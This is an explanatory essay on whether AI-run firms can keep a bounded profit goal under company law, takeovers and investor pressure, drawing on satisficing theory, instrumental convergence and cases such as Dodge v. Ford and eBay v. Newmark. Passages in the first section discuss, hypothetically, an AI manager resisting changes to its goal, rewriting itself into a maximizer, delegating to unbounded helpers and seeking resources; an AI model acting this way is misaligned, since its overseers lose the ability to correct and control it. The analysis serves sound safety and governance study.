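# Can an AI-run firm keep a limited goal? Shareholder duties, takeovers and venture finance

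## Bounded and maximizing mandates, and the argument that investors replace one with the other

An AI-run firm is a company that people own and in which an AI system makes most of the operating decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge, whom to hire and whether to open another site. This system, which may be a single model or a group of AI agents that split the work, is the firm's AI manager. Early examples are small, such as an office shop that the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude to run. An AI manager follows a mandate, which is the goal and limits that humans have set for it.

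A board of directors could give an AI manager a bounded mandate, such as reaching a certain profit and then leaving the business at its present size, or a maximizing one, such as earning as much as possible every year. Researchers who worry about very capable AI systems have reason to like bounded goals, since a manager that has met its goal has less use for more money and influence. But such a goal may not last inside a company. Directors answer to shareholders, shareholders can sell to people with other plans, and a young firm often depends on money from investors who expect it to grow. Any of these relationships may lead the people in charge to remove the limit.

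### Who can change the mandate

The AI manager owns no shares and has no seat on the board, so people choose its mandate. Economists who study delegation would call these people the principals, because the manager acts on their behalf.

By law, the board of directors has the authority to run the company. It can delegate daily business to an executive, a contractor or a piece of software, and a majority vote of the directors is normally enough to change the instructions. A controlling owner, such as a parent company or a founder with most of the votes, seldom instructs the manager directly but can replace directors who refuse to give the instructions the owner wants. Investors with a small stake can also have influence if they hold contractual rights. For example, a venture capital fund, which buys shares in young companies in the hope of selling them for much more, may have negotiated a board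 seat or a veto over the yearly budget. The fund cannot write the mandate by itself, but it can refuse to provide the next round of money until the board changes it.

Ordinary shareholders of a listed company rarely vote together, so they have little say over the mandate until someone combines their votes.

### A goal with an end point, in symbols

Let π stand for the firm's profit in a given year and T for a target that the principals have chosen. Under a maximizing mandate the AI manager ranks its options by

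U = π

so every further dollar counts as much as the one before. Under a bounded mandate it ranks them by

U = min(π, T)

which equals profit as long as profit is below the target, and stays at T however far profit rises above it. Another word for such a goal is satiable.

Larkfield, an invented company, washes linen for hotels. Its board has instructed the AI manager to earn $10m a year, pay it out to the shareholders and stop expanding. The firm earns exactly that. Then a site comes up for sale in the next city, and a second plant there would raise profit to $15m a year after all costs, including the cost of capital.

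With U = π, the manager compares 15 with 10 and builds. With U = min(π, 10), min(15, 10) and min(10, 10) are both 10, so the formula gives the manager no reason to build or to refrain. This makes it a weaker constraint than many people expect from a limited goal. Larkfield stays at one plant because of the separate instruction to stop expanding.

Risk can also break the tie. The table shows four options for Larkfield and the average score of each over the possible outcomes, under both mandates.

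| Option | Maximizing mandate: average profit | Bounded mandate: average of profit counted up to $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the business alone, $10m for certain | $10m | $10m |
| Build a plant that cannot fail, $15m for certain | $15m | $10m |
| Build a plant that may fail: 90% chance of $15m, 10% chance of $6m | $14.1m | $9.6m |
| Stake the whole firm: 1% chance of $1.2bn, otherwise nothing | $12m | $0.1m |

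A maximizing manager builds the plant that may fail, because an expected $14.1m is more than $10m. A bounded manager declines to build it, even without an order to stop expanding, because failure would cost $4m and success would add nothing that counts toward its goal.

The long shot in the last row shows why the cap has to apply to each outcome before averaging. If the board capped the average instead, the manager would compute min(12, 10) = 10 and rate a 99% chance of ruin as highly as a safe $10m. A commenter raised this problem under Armstrong's (2011) blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, using an agent that wants nine paperclips. The agent will make nine if the cap applies to the number of paperclips, but if it applies to the average, the agent will accept a tiny chance of an astronomical number.

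A target also has to be below the most the firm can earn, or it won't limit the manager. If Larkfield's board had set T at $20m when the firm could earn at most $15m, min(π, T) would equal π at every profit the firm could make, and the manager would behave exactly like a maximizer.

### Four things that look like a bounded mandate

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described the best-known way of settling for enough. He doubted that people can rank every possible outcome and pick the best, as economic theory then required. He proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first satisfactory option they find. In his example, a house seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Simon called this behaviour satisficing, though the term does not appear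 in the 1955 paper.

The seller still wants more money. Simon considered the objection that anyone would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, and one of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. In an appendix he worked out the acceptance price that maximizes the expected sale price. On any given day, it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well from tomorrow on. Few sellers know enough about future offers to calculate this, so they start high and adjust as offers come in. Satisficing in this sense is a search rule for someone who has limited information and always wants more money. Simon also suggested that a person who finds satisfactory options easily will raise the level that counts as satisfactory. A satisficing manager at Larkfield that reached $10m easily might aim for $12m the next year, whereas under a bounded mandate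 T stays where the principals set it.

Later writers have used "satisficing" more broadly. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) treats it as more than a way to approximate the best option with less computation. In its model, the agent tries rarely used actions while none meets the target, and sticks with an action once one does. This is closer to a bounded mandate, and it has the same weakness, because the agent never settles on an action if the target is too high.

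Profit maximization under side constraints is easier to tell apart from a bounded mandate. Suppose the board told Larkfield's manager to earn as much as it can without opening a second plant. The manager would keep trying to increase profit at the existing plant, through higher prices, longer shifts or harder bargaining with the detergent supplier. The constraint rules out some ways of raising profit, but the manager still aims to raise it as far as possible. The example mandate contains a similar constraint, the order to stop expanding, but the cap on profit makes the rest of it bounded. Simon noted that a planner can also turn a profit goal into a constraint by asking only for a plan that clears some minimum. Mandates can therefore be classified by which quantity, if any, the manager still gets credit for increasing.

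A cap on what investors may receive, by contrast, applies after the firm has earned its profit. Larkfield's shareholders could agree to take at most $10m a year and leave anything above that to a charity. The AI manager could still have U = π. With that goal, it would build the second plant, and the charity would collect the extra $5m. The cap does change who gains from growth, and so who is likely to press for it.

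Finally, a company may stay small because it has no worthwhile projects. Its manager would build a new plant if it earned back its cost, but none would, so the firm pays out its profit. An outsider could not distinguish this company from Larkfield by the accounts alone. The difference shows only when a good site comes up for sale. It matters to a potential buyer of the firm because a new mandate would add $5m a year at Larkfield and nothing at the company without projects.

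### Why AI safety researchers care about the end point

Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with almost any final goal, so systems with very different goals may pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts money, energy and computing capacity as a form of power to the extent that they help an agent towards any end it might have, but describes "any" as an idealization. A bounded mandate is one case where the idealization fails. If π is profit in millions, an eleventh million adds nothing under U = min(π, 10) once the tenth is secure, whereas under U = π it adds as much as the first.

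An agent may never be certain that it has met a limited goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. When it seems to have made them, it can always become slightly more confident by checking again, and it has no other goal that would give it a reason to stop. A simple goal can also give an agent a reason to survive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

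Larkfield faces a more ordinary version of the problem. Suppose its only plant has a 10% chance each year of a breakdown that cuts profit to $4m. Average profit, counted only up to the $10m cap, is then $9.4m. A second plant would bring in $15m in good years and still $10m when one plant breaks down, which raises the score to the full $10m. The bounded manager now wants the second plant as insurance, and only the order to stop expanding prevents it from building one. Without that order, the manager could go further, because spending profit above $10m doesn't lower its score. With $5m of surplus, it could spend all of it on small gains in certainty, such as a spare boiler that a maximizing manager would buy only if it earned back its price.

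A limited goal can also fail through delegation. A second commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that building a helper that maximizes may be an easy way to reach a modest target, and the helper may continue after the target is met. For example, Larkfield's manager could give purchasing to another AI agent with instructions to cut costs without limit.

Armstrong himself argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program may turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer is at least as good at reaching the satisficer's target. A reader gave an example. An agent aims for an expected nine paperclips. A coin toss gives it either eight paperclips or a choice between nine and ten. If it takes nine whenever nine is on offer, it can expect 8.5. If it makes itself a maximizer before the toss, it will choose ten over nine, so it can expect nine and meets its target. The example depends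 on an agent that values the tenth paperclip but stops trying once its expected total is high enough. If the agent's goal is instead min(paperclips, 9), nine and ten count the same, so its expected score is 8.5 either way and it gains nothing by rewriting itself. A board that wants a bounded firm should therefore put the cap in the goal itself.

The danger is smaller when a goal has a short deadline or takes few resources to achieve, as *Superintelligence 12* also notes, because a long investment in extra capacity isn't worthwhile in either case. A manager told to earn $10m this year has nothing left to secure once the books close, but one told to earn $10m every year still has next year's target to protect.

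Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives another reason to question how much safety a bounded mandate adds. He separates three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would still not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. In his view, the leading arguments do not establish the third claim. If he is right, a maximizing AI manager with ordinary scruples may be much less dangerous than the formula U = π suggests, and capping its goal prevents less harm. The bounded manager would still be safer than the maximizing one, because its scruples would need to hold on fewer occasions.

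### The argument in five premises

The case that bounded mandates will not last goes as follows.

1. The humans who own and govern an AI-run firm can rewrite its AI manager's mandate.
2. Company law obliges directors to prefer a maximizing mandate, or at least inclines them towards one.
3. Where directors keep a bounded mandate anyway, an outsider can gain by buying control of the firm and changing the mandate.
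4. A firm that needs money from outside shareholders has to accept a goal of growth to get it.
5. Bounded firms that escape all this lose ground to maximizing ones.

If these hold, few AI-run firms of any size will keep a bounded mandate for long.

Premise 1 is trivially true for most companies. It could fail if the owners had bound themselves, for instance with a company charter that only a very large majority can change, or if the AI manager resisted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* lists preserving its current goals among the intermediate aims that would help a system achieve many different final goals. In theory, though, a manager has less reason to resist the removal of a profit cap than the introduction of one. If the board removes Larkfield's cap and profit rises safely to $15m, the old objective min(π, 10) still equals 10, so a bounded manager loses nothing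 by the change. If the board instead imposes a $10m cap on a maximizing manager that could earn $15m, that manager loses $5m a year by its own objective. Real systems may not reason this way.

Premise 2 has a strong and a weak version. If the law obliges directors to maximize, a shareholder could get the cap removed by suing Larkfield's board. If the law only inclines them to maximize, through the way shareholders elect directors and companies pay them, a stubborn board could keep the firm to one plant for decades. Which version holds depends on what directors' legal duties require in practice.

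Under premise 3, the directors' views stop mattering. Larkfield's share price will reflect the $10m a year that investors expect. A buyer who can get a majority of the votes at around that price can install a new board, build the second plant and collect $15m a year. The premise holds only if the buyer can obtain the shares and would gain more than the purchase costs, including any extra that current shareholders demand to sell.

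Premise 4 concerns the money a firm needs at the start, or at any later point when it cannot fund itself. Larkfield now pays out $10m a year and needs no outside money, but somebody paid for its first plant. A lender owed $3m in a year receives at most $3m, so its return has the shape of min(π, T), and a firm with a limited goal can suit it well. A shareholder receives a part of whatever remains, with no upper limit. The premise is therefore about equity, meaning money raised by selling shares, and it applies most strongly to firms that need a great deal of equity before they earn anything.

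Premise 5, unlike the others, doesn't require anyone to change the mandate. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story in which companies hand management to software, those that automate slowly fall behind, and the survivors end up with objectives that he describes loosely as "maximizing production". Competitive pressure drives every version, whichever company or system takes a given step. The stories are scenarios and offer no evidence that this will happen. They are also about firms that refuse to automate, while Larkfield has already automated and may wash a sheet as cheaply as anyone. Larkfield gives up growth, which hurts it only if size itself lowers costs. Suppose size does lower costs, and a larger rival undercuts Larkfield until its profit drops to $7m. Below the target, min(π, 10) equals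 π, so the manager now has reason to fight for every dollar up to $10m, much as a maximizer would. The order to stop expanding could then cripple the firm. A board that wanted the firm to survive might lift that order for a while and then find it hard to restore.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 each describe a separate way for investors to replace a bounded mandate with a maximizing one, so refuting one premise does not refute the others. Even if a court rules that directors may keep a bounded mandate, a buyer may still acquire the company, and a founder whom no buyer can remove may still run out of cash. To show that a particular firm will keep its cap, a critic has to rule out every one of these threats that applies to it.

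This advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose that law, takeover and the need for equity each had an even chance of undoing a firm's cap. If the chances were independent, one firm in eight would escape all three. But more would escape, because the same facts often protect a firm from several of these threats at once. If one family owns 80% of Larkfield and likes it the way it is, nobody can buy control without the family's consent, few other shareholders are left to sue, and a firm that can pay out its whole profit each year doesn't need new ones. A company with scattered shareholders and a constant need for cash is exposed to all three threats. How many bounded mandates last will depend mostly on which of these two kinds of company AI managers end up running.

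## What company law requires directors to pursue

Directors are fiduciaries, meaning they manage something for others' benefit and owe them more than parties to an ordinary contract owe each other. American courts divide these obligations into two duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and pay attention before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves or some other cause.

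The directors of Larkfield, the invented laundry firm, would be careless if they turned down the second plant without reading the cost estimate, and disloyal if they did so because one of them owned a rival laundry in that city. A bounded mandate raises a less obvious case, in which the directors have read the whole estimate, stand to gain nothing personally, and turn the plant down because they think $10m a year is enough profit for one company. Premise 2, the claim that company law pushes directors towards a maximizing mandate, depends largely on how a judge would treat these directors.

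### The duty and its enforcement

More than half of listed US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its judges have written much of the doctrine. The most important part here is the business judgment rule. Chandler (2010) set it out in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* for the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes. The judge starts by presuming that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless someone rebuts that presumption, the decision stands if the judge can attribute it to any rational business purpose. The directors don't have to show that it was the best choice available.

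To rebut the presumption, a shareholder needs evidence that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, lacked important information or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that what they did was fair. Hamermesh and Strine (2017), in *Fiduciary Principles and Delaware Corporation Law*, describe the same pattern across the field. Judges let directors take risks and make mistakes while their interests match those of the shareholders who elect them, but review decisions more closely when they suspect a conflict.

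The standard directors should meet is therefore much higher than the one judges enforce. A careless board may breach its duty without being held liable, especially since Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The law professor Jonathan Macey has argued that directors have a duty to maximize shareholders' wealth but that judges can hardly ever enforce it, because they cannot disprove a director's claim to be pursuing profit. On his account, directors get into trouble when they stop making that claim. The people in control had stopped making it in the two best-known American cases on the subject.

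### Dodge v. Ford

In 1916 Henry Ford controlled the Ford Motor Company, which had just finished its most prosperous year. He intended to pay only the regular dividend of $1.2m a year, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and spend the accumulated money on doubling his factory and building a smelter to make iron from ore. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued for a special dividend and an end to the expansion.

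Ostrander wrote the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). The company held nearly $54m in cash and municipal bonds and could expect a profit of more than $60m in the coming year. Ostrander calculated that the company would give up at least $48m by selling 600,000 cars at the lower price. Henry Ford had said that he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of his industrial system, and he had set no date for paying special dividends again. He gave Ostrander the impression that he thought his company had made too much money. Kawaguchi's article on the case quotes the law professor M. Todd Henderson, who ranks Ford's testimony among the worst that any corporate defendant has given.

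Ford's lawyers argued that humanitarian motives do not make an otherwise lawful expansion unlawful. Ostrander answered that people organize a business corporation "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors can choose the means to that end, including wages, hours and prices, but they cannot change the end. He accepted that a company might build a hospital for its workers as an incidental expense, but not that it could adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' cost.

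Ostrander then let the expansion go ahead. He wrote that "judges are not business experts", and nobody could estimate what the larger business would eventually earn because Ford could raise his prices again at any time. The company's record suggested capable management, and Ostrander was not convinced that Ford's motives, so far as they affected the running of the business, threatened the shareholders. The dividend was easier to decide because the company would have kept almost $30m in cash and bonds even if it had paid for the whole plan at once, at a cost of a little over $24m, and more money came in every day. The court affirmed an order to distribute $19.3m and reversed nearly everything else in the lower court's decree.

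Ostrander's statement about a company's purpose weighs against a bounded mandate, because a cap on how much profit counts changes that purpose. The court's order is a much smaller threat. The Dodge brothers complained that Ford kept their money to grow, whereas Larkfield pays out its whole profit and refuses to grow. A judge who ordered Larkfield to pay a dividend would find nothing left to distribute. Its shareholders would need an order to build the second plant, and Ostrander declined to judge whether Ford's factory was wise, even though Henry Ford had come close to saying that profit was not his aim.

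### eBay v. Newmark

Craigslist, a classified advertising website, is about the closest example in the case law to a firm with a limited goal. At the time of the lawsuit, it had about 34 employees and made no great effort to maximize its profit. It published nearly all its listings free, charging only for job advertisements in some cities and for apartments in New York, yet it was the most used classifieds site in the United States.

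Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares. From 2002 the third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, demanded that they charge for more of the site. They resisted, and in 2004 he sold his shares to the auction company eBay. eBay paid $32m for a 28.4% stake, with $16m going to Knowlton and $8m each to Newmark and Buckmaster. In 2007 eBay launched a competing American site. Its contract with the other two owners allowed this, but as a result eBay lost its veto over changes to craigslist's charter and became free to sell its shares to anyone. On 1 January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, adopted three measures, and eBay sued over all of them. The judge, William Chandler, applied a different test to each.

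| Measure | Effect on eBay | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights plan | Hampered eBay in buying more shares and stopped it from selling its stake as one block | Enhanced scrutiny: directors must show a reasonable response to a real threat | Cancelled |
| Staggered board, with one of the three seats up for election each year | eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director | Business judgment rule | Upheld |
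| One new share for every five on which an owner gave craigslist a right of first refusal | eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9% | Entire fairness: directors must prove a fair price and fair dealing | Cancelled |

A rights plan, or poison pill, usually lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once one shareholder's stake passes a set level, which makes it ruinous to pass that level. Newmark and Buckmaster defended theirs as protection for craigslist's culture of public service. They argued that after their deaths, eBay might buy shares from their heirs and start charging for everything. They relied on a 1990 ruling that let Time's directors defend the journalistic culture of their magazines.

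Chandler did not think that ruling protected culture as an end in itself. Directors can pay higher wages, give to charity or encourage a particular culture, he wrote, but this must lead at some point to value for shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to prove that it did, and nothing at trial suggested that they had compared their strategy with any alternative. He found that their real aim was to punish eBay for competing. He also could not accept a rights plan justified by a policy that openly aimed not to maximize the company's economic value. Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit company and taken millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He added that the plan didn't fit its purpose, because the two men could preserve the culture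 for as long as they held the majority, whoever owned eBay's shares.

The court upheld the staggered board because there was an ordinary business reason for it. eBay was a competitor, and craigslist had reason to keep it from learning the confidential information that the board discussed.

eBay did not ask Chandler to make craigslist charge for more listings, and he did not do so. He left the policy of modest profit alone and struck down a device for making it outlast its supporters. Majority owners who want a bounded mandate can probably keep it on the same terms, for as long as they hold the majority. If they openly reject shareholder value, though, they cannot use the company's own powers to protect the mandate from whoever comes after them.

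### Whether the law demands shareholder value

Leo Strine, who succeeded Chandler and later became Delaware's chief justice, reads both cases literally. In *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea That For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit* (2012), he calls it naive to treat companies as moral beings when only those who supply capital can vote. He writes that BP stood to collect all the profit from deep drilling in the Gulf of Mexico while others would bear most of the environmental risk, and he concludes that governments must set the limits. In a 2015 article, summarized in AcaWiki's *The Dangers of Denial*, Strine argues that shareholders are the only group with power over directors under Delaware's company statute, and that anyone who wants to protect employees or communities should ask for new legislation.

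Judges almost never enforce such a duty, but Bainbridge's *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine* (2004) explains why this need not undermine Strine's position. Judges stay out of business decisions because they are bad at reviewing them and because fear of lawsuits would make directors timid, so their restraint does not give directors permission to pursue something else.

The duty is also narrower than some investors would like. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed a claim against Meta's directors. The plaintiff argued that most shareholders own a little of every company, so directors should avoid profits that damage the wider economy. Laster held that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that one company. Directors may still consider a wide range of issues in seeking long-term value for that company, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's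 summary, *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*. Even so, the ruling weakens an attractive argument for a bounded mandate, which is that a pension fund with shares in hundreds of firms might prefer that no AI-run firm among them expand without limit at the others' expense. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can't justify a profit cap by that preference alone.

Lynn Stout, a law professor, became the best-known critic of this reading. Stout (2007), in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford*, treats Ostrander's statement about profit as a side remark that the court did not need to award the dividend. In her view, the case was about what a controlling owner owes to minority shareholders, and modern courts let directors lower profits for other ends as long as they don't enrich themselves. She also argued that shareholders have no single interest to maximize, since some hold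 their shares for a week and others for decades, and some care about more than money.

Elhauge's *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005) argues that directors have legal discretion to give up some profit, not merely a practical ability to hide that they are doing so. State statutes authorize corporate donations without requiring a benefit to the company, and many states let directors weigh the interests of employees and communities. Companies usually avoid testing this discretion. Temple Law School's *The Purpose of a Corporation* notes that the standard defence of even a charitable gift is that it improves the company's image and so eventually benefits shareholders.

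Rhee (2018) finds that scholars almost universally call shareholder primacy a norm and rarely call it law, and that its legal status is still uncertain. Rasmusen (2014) quotes two standard statements of directors' objective. The American Law Institute's is "enhancing corporate profit and shareholder gain", while a Delaware judge's requires directors to try "to maximize the long-run interests" of stockholders. Larkfield's $10m a year arguably satisfies the first, but under the second its directors need a reason for turning down another $5m.

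Both camps expect a director who gives a plausible business reason to win in court nearly every time. They disagree about a director who openly gives up profit and expects no benefit to shareholders in return. Such directors are rare in ordinary companies, where nobody has to write down the point at which the company should stop seeking more profit. A board that instructs an AI manager to place no value on profit above $10m has written that down, so the disagreement matters in practice for an AI-run firm.

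*The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (Friedman, 1970) is often quoted in this dispute, but its argument is moral. Friedman reasoned that executives work for the shareholders, so an executive who spends company money on social causes is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax, without having been elected to do either. He thought executives should run the business as its owners wish, which he expected would generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.

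Friedman's argument rests on the owners' wishes, so it does not rule out every limited goal. He accepted that people might set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, and that a sole proprietor who takes a lower return is spending his own money. If all Larkfield's owners want to stop at $10m, a manager who expands anyway breaks Friedman's rule. Friedman's idea may still influence directors, though. Rhee describes Strine's 2012 essay as embracing it, and a director who accepts it may remove a cap that no judge would have struck down.

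### The British statute

Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders, as a whole. In doing so, the director must have regard to long-term consequences, employees, suppliers and customers, the community and the environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between members. Lawyers call this "enlightened shareholder value" because the director must consider all these factors but still act for the shareholders' benefit.

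British judges ask what the director honestly believed, so they are about as reluctant to intervene as Delaware judges. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental group with 27 shares in Shell, sue the company's directors over their climate strategy.

A lesser-known subsection of the Act gives a bounded firm more room. Where a company's purposes include something other than the benefit of its members, directors must promote those purposes too. If Larkfield were British, its constitution could say that it exists to run one laundry for local hotels, and its directors would have a duty to respect that. Shareholders with three quarters of the votes could normally change the constitution back.

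*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, compares versions of this duty across the common-law world, arranging them from strict shareholder primacy to models that give more weight to employees and others. It examines the codes of Britain, Canada, New Zealand and India, and focuses mainly on workers whom companies replace with AI agents. It argues that under shareholder primacy, a board that adopts AI to cut costs is acting in line with its duty.

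The article treats whether and how to use AI as a strategic decision for the board, subject to the same duty as any other decision. It considers that duty flexible enough for the task, though rarely enforced, and predicts that public expectations and reputational risk will also influence directors. If the article is right, choosing an AI manager's mandate needs no new legal category, and a board that limits the AI manager's goal has to be able to give the same kind of reasons as a board that sells a factory.

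### Three mandates for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield is an ordinary Delaware company with several shareholders, and its board adopts this mandate: "Earn $10m a year, pay it out and stay at one plant, because a firm without debt, in a business its managers know, is more likely to survive a recession." A shareholder who wanted the second plant could use the firm's own figures to challenge this reasoning, since a second plant would also protect Larkfield against a breakdown at the first. But a judge applying the business judgment rule would not decide who was right. The directors would probably win if they had looked at those figures and honestly preferred to avoid debt, but they would be in a worse position if they had never asked for them.

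That mandate is safe in court because the directors justify it as benefiting shareholders in the long run, but it is less durable because they must continue to believe this. If lenders offered the money on easy terms and the risk of a recession fell, an honest board might have to conclude that the cap no longer served its purpose.

Suppose the mandate tells the AI manager to earn $10m a year and stop, without giving a reason. It could still survive a legal challenge, because the judge asks whether the decision *can* be attributed to a rational business purpose, and the company's lawyers will suggest several. Evidence of what the directors actually thought could undermine that defence. Emails in which they agree that $10m is plenty for anyone would put them in a position close to Henry Ford's, as would emails saying that large AI-run firms are bad for society and that Larkfield's shareholders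 should bear the cost of preventing one.

Directors may have a better argument for a cap if they honestly fear that an AI manager with an open-ended goal would harm the company. Such a manager might break a competition law, provoke a regulator or risk the firm on an unlikely bet, and the company would pay for the damage. The board can then defend the cap as ordinary risk control. Chandler pointed out that craigslist's free listings might be essential to its business, because they drew the users that landlords and employers paid to reach. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they defended the free listings as a culture without showing that this culture was profitable.

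Even a shareholder who proved bad faith would have trouble getting the remedy he wanted. Damages would be hard to calculate because nobody can say with confidence what a plant that was never built would have earned, and few judges would want to order its construction. A court would be more likely to cancel the instruction. The board would then choose a new mandate, and it might adopt another cap and record its reasons more carefully in the minutes.

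Suppose one person owns all of Larkfield and sets the cap because she likes the business as it is. If Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected, Chandler wrote, "there would be no one to object." The same is true of her cap. If a parent company owns all the shares, the directors serve the parent, and only the parent's own shareholders can complain. Creditors gain a say only if the firm becomes insolvent. If the owner sells or gives away even a small stake, she owes duties to the minority as the controlling shareholder. eBay would not have sued Craigslist if Knowlton had never held shares.

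### Why a written mandate is easier to attack

Many human managers behave as if they had a bounded mandate, forgoing profit for an easier life or other ends. Economists call the forgone profit managerial slack. When such a manager decides not to expand into the next city, they will say that the site looked risky, and may believe it. No document records the real reason, and the business judgment rule protects a decision made because a site looked risky.

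An AI manager leaves more evidence than a human one. Its written mandate gives no value to profit above $10m. If the manager keeps a log, an entry may also show that it valued the new site at $15m a year, scored both options at 10 and declined the site. That entry would let an outsider tell whether Larkfield had a cap or merely lacked good projects, even if the accounts did not. In *eBay* and *Dodge*, the shareholders had to get such admissions from human witnesses.

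But a written mandate also protects directors who have good reasons. Chandler faulted craigslist's directors for not making an informed comparison of strategies, and preparing a mandate gives a board an occasion to make one. Larkfield's board could record that it had compared one plant with two, and why it preferred one.

The board could also word the cap as a limit on the AI manager, its delegate. The resolution would have the company pursue the long-term value of its shares, but give the manager no credit for profit above $10m and bar it from expanding without the board's approval. The manager would still follow U = min(π, 10). In Ostrander's terms, though, the board would have chosen a means and kept the end. This wording makes the cap easier to defend in court, but also easier to remove, because the board could approve the second plant whenever it changed its mind.

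### Fewer lawsuits since 2025

Two American states have recently made it harder for shareholders to sue. Delaware did so in March 2025 by amending its company statute. Shareholders often ask to inspect a company's records before suing, and the amendment limits them mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. Shareholders could probably inspect a mandate that Larkfield's board adopted by resolution, but probably not the AI manager's daily log. A shareholder whose lawsuit got past the early stages could still demand the log as evidence.

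The same amendments help controlling owners who do business with their own companies. For most such deals, approval by either disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders is now enough to protect the owner. This could matter if, say, the founder of an AI-run firm also owned the company that supplied its AI manager.

Texas went further in May 2025, when it wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies and for others that choose it. To win, a shareholder must rebut the presumption in the directors' favour and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. Listed companies may also require a minimum stake, of up to 3%, to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit shareholders bring on the company's behalf. At 3%, a shareholder in a company worth $1bn would need $30m of shares. The Dodge brothers, with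 10%, and eBay, with 28.4%, would both have met that threshold, so the change mostly stops small shareholders.

These laws weaken the strong version of premise 2, in which a shareholder gets a cap removed by suing. They barely affect the weak version, because shareholders in Texas and Delaware still elect the directors and can replace a board that wins in court.

### Ways out of the ordinary corporation

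Founders who want a bounded mandate to be more legally secure can change the rules before outsiders invest. In *McRitchie*, Laster noted that Delaware's statute lets founders tailor directors' duties in the charter, and he suggested this route to anyone who wanted directors to serve diversified investors. Larkfield's founders could try to write a limit on its size into the charter, so that later shareholders would buy with notice of it. It is less certain how far an ordinary company's charter could go in giving up shareholder profit, since Delaware offers separate legal forms for people who want that.

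One of these is the public benefit corporation, or PBC, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The law protects their decision if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Only shareholders, not the people the benefit is meant to help, can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2m worth in a listed company if that is less.

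The PBC form allows a limited goal but does not require one. A PBC could have an AI manager maximize profit if its directors believed that this struck the right balance. The form also does little to justify a cap unrelated to the stated benefit. If Larkfield's charter named secure local jobs as its benefit, the directors could argue that a single stable plant serves it, but if the charter named clean rivers, they would have little basis for stopping at $10m.

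A Delaware company can also give up PBC status without much difficulty. Until 2020 this took the votes of two thirds of its shares, but since then a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more. A buyer with a majority of the votes could therefore remove the public benefit from the charter and the cap from the mandate.

The Delaware limited liability company, or LLC, gives founders the most freedom. Its owners, called members, run it under a contract among themselves, and the statute lets that contract restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties. The contract cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which bars a party from defeating the bargain through arbitrary or unreasonable conduct. If the contract doesn't address fiduciary duties, the usual ones apply.

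Eliminating the duties would stop a member from arguing either that Larkfield's managers must pursue more than $10m or that they must not. To hold the managers to the cap, the members would have to write it into the contract and require everyone's consent to change it. Someone who bought every other share would then need the last member's consent to build the second plant.

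## How a takeover threatens a firm that has stopped expanding

A shareholder who cannot get a judge to remove Larkfield's profit cap can still sell to someone who will remove it. According to premise 3, somebody will want to buy control to do this, because a firm that turns down profitable projects is worth more to an owner who would accept them. Suppose that Larkfield is a listed company with many small shareholders, since a family with 80% of the votes could refuse every offer.

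### From a low share price to a new board

The law professor Henry Manne introduced the idea of a market for corporate control in a 1965 article. At the time, economists and lawyers judged mergers almost entirely by their effect on competition, as McChesney recalls in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (1999). Manne argued that control of a company is valuable even to a buyer who gains no monopoly or economies of scale, because the buyer can change the management.

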